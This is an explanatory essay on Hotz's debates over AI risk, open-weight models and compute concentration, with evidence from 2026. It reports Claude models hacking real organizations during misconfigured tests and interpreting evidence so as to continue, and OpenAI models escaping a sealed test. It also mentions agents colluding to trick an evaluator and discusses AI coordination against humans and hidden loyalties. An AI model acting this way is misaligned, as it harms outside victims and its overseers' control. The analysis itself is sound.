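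Some LessWrong commenters also pointed out that an AI cannot tell whether the code it receives is the code the other AI is running. An AI that planned a betrayal would send a cooperative program and run a different one, so any proof about the program it sent would be worthless. One commenter suggested that each AI submit a negotiating program to a neutral computer that reveals only the outcome. That would keep the AIs' own code secret, but it leaves open who would enforce the deal. Another proposed a timing test in which one AI sends the other a program that takes 10 seconds on a known chip and would take 20 in any simulation. If the answer comes back after 10.5 seconds, the other AI ran the program on that chip, unless it has secretly built a faster one.

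Nobody in the discussion showed that two hostile AIs could reliably verify each other, so Hotz's doubt about provable trust stands. But AIs may not need proof to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues modeled programs that have only partial information about each other, such as that they belong to the same model family. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. This weakens Hotz's argument, because publishing weights lets every AI inspect the models that others are likely to be running, many of which would be closely related to its own. His argument also concerns a game played once, but AIs that share a world would meet repeatedly and could punish a betrayal the next time. Duclaux and colleagues also mention 2026 incidents in which AI agents helped each other trick an evaluator, some ending their own runs to do so.

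Humans would not necessarily be safe even if Hotz is right that AIs cannot trust each other. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* objects that AIs that fail to cooperate with each other need not be friendly to people. Hotz described factions of AIs joining to defeat a rival and divide its resources. To defeat humans, such an alliance would need to last only until they were beaten. Hotz's argument also relies on AIs resisting a power-seeking system, as in his Azure example. If AIs cannot trust each other, the defenders will find it hard to unite against a strong attacker, and if they can, attackers can unite too.

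### How commentators judged the debates

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought the debate with Yudkowsky went well for about half its length and that Hotz had prepared good questions. He thought Hotz wrongly assumed that refuting any one step in Yudkowsky's scenario would show that people were safe. But he also thought Yudkowsky hurt his own case by insisting that superintelligent AIs would cooperate, since many listeners would not believe this and his argument did not need it. Hotz closed by describing a future in which AIs fight each other forever. Mowshowitz thought such a world would clearly end up with no humans in it, and could not see why Hotz was content with it.

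In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2023) thought Hotz lost. He took Hotz's main argument to be that people would have time to respond, and answered that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken only a few years. He thought Yudkowsky was probably right, but added that hardly anything works the first time, including a takeover, so early failures would be conspicuous and would warn people. As an example, he imagined someone publishing an AI agent that rents a swarm of drones to kill an activist in London, followed by dozens of copycat attacks and new laws within days.

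This version of Hotz's argument about time is better than the one he gave on stage because it explains what people would do with the time. But it relies on governments cracking down after the first attacks, when copies of the agent would already be widespread.

"Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky" describes Hotz's arguments as unpersuasive and Yudkowsky's as not very skillful either. Some LessWrong readers moved toward Hotz. One had expected human-level AI within one to three years and now expected it in closer to ten. Another agreed with Hotz on the bigger picture but thought he needed to work out his individual points.

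Hotz's most thorough defender on LessWrong compared a rogue superintelligence to the Batmobile. In the comics, Batman's car is far beyond anything the police own, but real police could use the same industry to build something nearly as good. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would arrive in a world full of slightly weaker AIs, which people could use to fight it. People could also build AIs with no memory between tasks and no outside contact, which would keep them from joining a conspiracy. Others on LessWrong replied that the smarter AIs would be more likely to play humans off against each other, and that an isolated AI asked to design a chip could hide a radio receiver in it.

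### How good AI would stop bad AI

Mowshowitz discussed the practical side of this in *AI #27*, in August 2023, in response to an exchange between Nora Belrose, who opposed regulating AI by fixed capability thresholds, and the AI critic Gary Marcus. Belrose argued, much like Hotz, that the harm an AI can do depends on its power relative to other AIs, so AI can defend against AI by detecting propaganda or by designing vaccines that spread from person to person. Marcus agreed in principle, but said the best existing examples were spam and malware filters, neither of them great.

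Mowshowitz thought that assuming attackers had the advantage was "the way to bet", although they did not always have it. A defender has to choose in advance what to protect, and an attacker can see those choices and strike elsewhere. Vaccinating people in advance against engineered diseases, for example, would cost many orders of magnitude more than the cheapest attack still possible. He thought society coped today because it could punish people severely and because no individual was much more powerful than the rest, but he did not expect either condition to last. If a defender's AI had to keep pace with an attacker's, its owners would have to give it more and more control.

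Mowshowitz also challenged Hotz's reason for wanting open AI, arguing that someone has to notice an attack before a good AI can stop it. He used the example of a society that wants to prevent deepfake pornography. It can ban open image models and make companies block such requests. It can allow open models and search everyone's private data for the images. Or it can allow open models, accept that people will make the images in private, and punish the few it catches. The last option preserves the most freedom, and a society could live with it for many harms. But punishment comes too late for a weapon that someone can build on a private computer, so the society would have to either restrict the models or watch everyone who runs one.

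## Evidence on Hotz's premises since the debates

### Harm that nobody ordered

In June 2023 Hotz told Fridman that an AI would write a virus only because a person had told it to. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed cases that only partly fit this claim. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described Claude models breaking into the real systems of three organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. That September, Anthropic added a fourth case in a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

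All four began with a standard exercise in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking. But the tests, built by an outside partner, were misconfigured and left internet access open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. An internal research model stopped once it realized that its environment was real, but in most reruns it continued.

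People had set the hacking tasks, as Hotz would expect, but nobody had intended the targets to be real systems. In July Anthropic attributed this mainly to the faulty setup, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It revised that explanation after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

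This is autonomous harm, which Hotz had dismissed as a B-movie plot, but it is very different from the machine with its own aims that Yudkowsky fears. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between models and no concealment. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models.

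OpenAI was also affected. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

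The incidents weaken Hotz's argument that an AI on your own machine will be on your side. Anthropic trained and ran these models itself, and they still did things it didn't want. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior, but someone running an open-weight model at home would have to set up similar monitors, and could run the model without them.

The programmer who writes as antirez drew nearly the opposite lesson in July 2026. He expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading lab, where the newest models run first, and considers open-weight models the mildest of the risks. He may well be right about the first accident, but the number that follow depends on how many people run models of that strength and how carefully they run them.

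### What an open model adds for attackers

People also misuse closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped a large cyberattack run mostly by its model Claude, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Although keeping the weights private didn't prevent these attempts, it let Anthropic see them and cut them off.

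The case against publishing weights therefore depends on how much an open model adds to what attackers can already get. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called this the marginal risk. Suppose an attacker succeeds 4% of the time using search engines and closed models, and 5% of the time using a new open model. The marginal risk of publishing it is one percentage point. They also considered existing defenses and how easily people could defend against the added risk. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for fake intimate images of real people. They found too little evidence to judge the marginal risk for most other kinds of misuse.

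This is a more careful version of Hotz's reply to Fridman about bombs, that anyone serious could find the information anyway. A weakness is that once a capable open model is available, the next one adds little risk, so each release in a series can look almost harmless while the total risk grows.

The 2024 judgment about software flaws now looks out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models* that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an AI Security Institute estimate of four to seven months and added that users can remove an open model's guardrails.

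Later that month Epoch AI reported an experiment on Firefox, the open-source web browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can use a fix to find the flaw and attack anyone still running the old version. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used this method to produce attacks on six Firefox releases. The attacks worked after a single click and cost roughly $1,000 each.

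Skilled people could already find a flaw by studying its fix. The model makes this easy, and because its weights are public, no company can refuse or notice the request. An open model therefore probably does add risk in this case.

Defenders have AI too, but they depend on slower steps, such as sorting bug reports. Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, describes how AI-written reports are flooding the volunteers who maintain software. Sorting them takes so long that patches may start to arrive late, and some programs that pay for bug reports have closed or banned AI-written submissions. Software is still one of the easier things to defend, because an update can reach millions of computers in days, much faster than a vaccine can reach millions of people.

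### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing. The early users included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. This is close to the arrangement Hotz said he had no respect for, in which only trusted authorities get access, and here a private company decided who was trusted.

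Some doubted that the model was unusual enough to justify this. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that it was not clearly better than other models at finding software bugs. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, also found the gain in finding bugs unclear, but it found a real jump in the ability to exploit them, about seven months ahead of the trend. That jump is a reason for caution even if Schneier is right, because a bug does little harm until someone can exploit it.

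Others doubted Anthropic's motive. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen asked whether the company simply lacked the compute to serve everyone. Altman called the warnings fear-based marketing and said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group. In 2023, Hotz had made much the same complaint about Altman's own proposal to license AI. Andreessen and Altman both had interests at stake, and the danger could be real even if Anthropic exaggerated it.

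Despite the restriction, a group on Discord, a chat service, had gained access to the model by April 24, according to *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026). A security specialist told Fortune that China would have an equivalent within five or six months and an open-source version would follow within a year or two. If those forecasts are about right, trusted access gives defenders a head start of months. Risky Bulletin reported that Mythos had found thousands of critical bugs, but the head start protects people only if someone fixes them in time.

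On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. When a request touches a risky topic, a weaker model answers instead and the user sees a notice. At first, Anthropic also switched models without telling the user if its system suspected distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts that AI researchers objected and that Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible. The episode bears out Hotz's distrust of cloud computing, since it showed that the owner of the hardware can reduce the service without the user knowing, which nobody can do to a model on a home computer.

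Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, shares Hotz's fear of a few people controlling AI. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Mythos highlighted the problem of concentrated power, but that open models could become an even greater danger because anyone can strip out their safeguards.

### Cheaper AI and more concentrated compute

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The companies' plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, based on those Fortune listed in October 2026 in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Anthropic, one of the AI developers that rent this equipment, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of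 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Meanwhile, reaching a given level of AI capability has become much cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. The rate varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost fell about 24-fold a year on one set of math problems and only about threefold on another.

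Capabilities also reach people who want to run a model themselves. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Many of these models are too large for a home computer, but its review of 2025 found that the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier.

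These figures look good for Hotz if the aim is access to a fixed level of capability, since a household can have within about a year what only a leading lab has today. They look much worse if the aim is a share of the frontier, because by then the lab has better models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the difference with one open model, GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index of capability. That matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model available when GLM-5.2 came out scored 60. Such comparisons also leave out models that labs use only internally, like the research model in Anthropic's incidents.

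Falling prices alone don't close this gap. If a dollar buys 13 times as much, it does so for both the household and Anthropic, so the ratio between them stays the same, and that ratio is what matters in Hotz's chicken-farm analogy. A year-old home AI may be enough to protect its owner from a scammer using the same open model, but it is less likely to work against a government or company with the newest models and a thousand times the compute.

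Competition gives the labs a reason to sell widely. A June 2026 post on programmer Willison's blog (2026) argues that a lab earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay hurts the lab. Selling widely spreads access, but the lab can still withdraw the service. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the universities behind much of the original research can no longer afford to work at that level. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), which compares today's systems to the mainframes of the 1960s, adds that closed models face more restrictions and that the United States is falling behind on open ones. On the whole, the evidence supports Hotz's fear of concentration more than his proposal to spread compute and models.

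### Resilience or oversight

Two long works from 2025 present parts of Hotz's argument without his libertarian politics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They expect it to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations and laws change slowly. They oppose nonproliferation policies, which limit who can have powerful models, because they think such limits are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone.

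Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They also argue that a model often cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones. A request for a persuasive email looks the same from a marketer as from a scammer, so they would stop the scam at the email filter or the bank. Hotz's propaganda filter is a similar defense, but he left defense mostly to individuals and their machines, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to invest in it. In the Firefox case, that could mean delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. Their approach works less well against an attack that does irreversible damage the first time.

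*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains more precisely than Hotz did how AI could concentrate power. A coup has always needed many people, such as soldiers and officials, and any of them could refuse. If AI can do their jobs, a few leaders no longer need their cooperation. The report describes three ways this could happen:

- Leaders replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
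- Someone builds hidden loyalties into AI systems that others then rely on, including armies.
- A small group gains exclusive access to capabilities that help in seizing power, such as hacking and strategy.

Hotz's remedy mainly addresses the last of these. Publishing weights also lets outsiders look for hidden loyalties, but these are hard to find. A tinybox owner who runs a downloaded model at home still has to trust whoever trained it, because they may have trained it to serve someone else's interests.

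The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* rely mostly on institutions. The paper recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and protect them from tampering. It recommends that governments set rules for official uses of AI and buy from more than one supplier. It also recommends giving powerful capabilities to several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. This differs from both futures Hotz compared, because it divides access among bodies that can check each other. Hotz's question about who the trusted authorities are applies here too, and it is a serious objection when the likely plotters include heads of government and of AI companies.

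### What tiny corp shipped and what Hotz wrote

tiny corp delivered the computer it had promised, though later than planned. It put the tinybox on hold in early 2024 because of problems with AMD's drivers, according to Tom's Hardware, and then offered both an AMD version for $15,000 and an Nvidia version for $25,000. A larger model followed at $40,000. The company's own description still rated the AMD version's driver "Mediocre".

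By 2026 there were new versions. The specifications below come from tiny corp and the 2026 prices from TechPulse, a technology site.

| Machine | Graphics cards | Compute | Price | Price per petaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AMD tinybox | six RX 7900 XTX | 738 teraflops | $15,000 | about $20,300 |
| red v2 | four RX 9070 XT | 778 teraflops | $12,000 | about $15,400 |
| green v2 Blackwell | four RTX PRO 6000 | 3,086 teraflops | $65,000 | about $21,100 |
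| exabox (planned for 2027) | several hundred | about 1 exaflop | about $10 million | about $10,000 |

The cheapest petaflop on sale costs about a quarter less than it did in the first tinybox, while the cost of a given AI capability has fallen many times over. Better models and software have therefore done far more than tiny corp's hardware to make AI affordable for ordinary people. The red v2 has 64 GB of memory, down from 144 GB in its predecessor, and can't hold the largest LLaMA at two bytes per parameter. Owners can store the parameters at lower precision or use one of the smaller models that have since outperformed LLaMA.

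Tinybox sales have been small. At the end of 2025, Hotz reported sales of $2 million a year, which is roughly 50 to 130 machines at prices between $15,000 and $40,000. The machine requires no account and has no tracking, according to tinygrad's documentation, which includes the line "This petaflop is your petaflop." The tinybox gives a few enthusiasts the independence Hotz wanted, but it has not changed who holds most of the world's compute.

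The exabox is meant for much richer customers. It is a shipping container full of graphics cards, and buyers can reserve one with a refundable $100,000 deposit, according to daily.dev. tiny corp says it could train a model the size of Kimi, a large Chinese open-weight model, in ten weeks. That estimate is arithmetically sound, since a one-exaflop machine running at half its maximum speed performs about 3 × 10^24 operations in that time. A red v2 at the same efficiency would need roughly 240 years, even if the model fit in its memory. The exabox could let a university or a mid-sized company train its own large model, which no tinybox owner can do. But Anthropic's compute spending in one quarter would pay for about a thousand exaboxes.

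Hotz's political position has changed little. In March 2026 he published *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism* on his blog, arguing that companies use talk of safety to keep people dependent on AI they can only rent. According to AI Productivity's *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System*, he wants competing families of models, local computing on affordable hardware, and the right for people to inspect and alter the systems they use. Where full openness is impractical, he would accept models that outsiders can audit. The same article criticizes the essay for giving no numbers or concrete examples of harm. It also objects that a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude in half a minute, unlike a medieval serf, who couldn't change lords.

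In the essay, Hotz improves on his 2023 claim that power goes to bad people by arguing that labs with so much compute and talent centralize power whoever runs them. This argument doesn't depend on a low opinion of Altman or anyone else, and it fits the spending figures.

His view of AI seems to have changed more since 2023, when he thought it might well kill most people. In a June 2025 interview on the technology show TBPN, he called artificial general intelligence a meaningless marketing term and compared it to rebranded Excel. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses people, and in a 2026 blog post he asked for a response to it that would describe an investment bubble unwinding instead of doom. He still wants everyone to have AI, but he now focuses more on dependence on a few companies and less on the catastrophe he described to Fridman.
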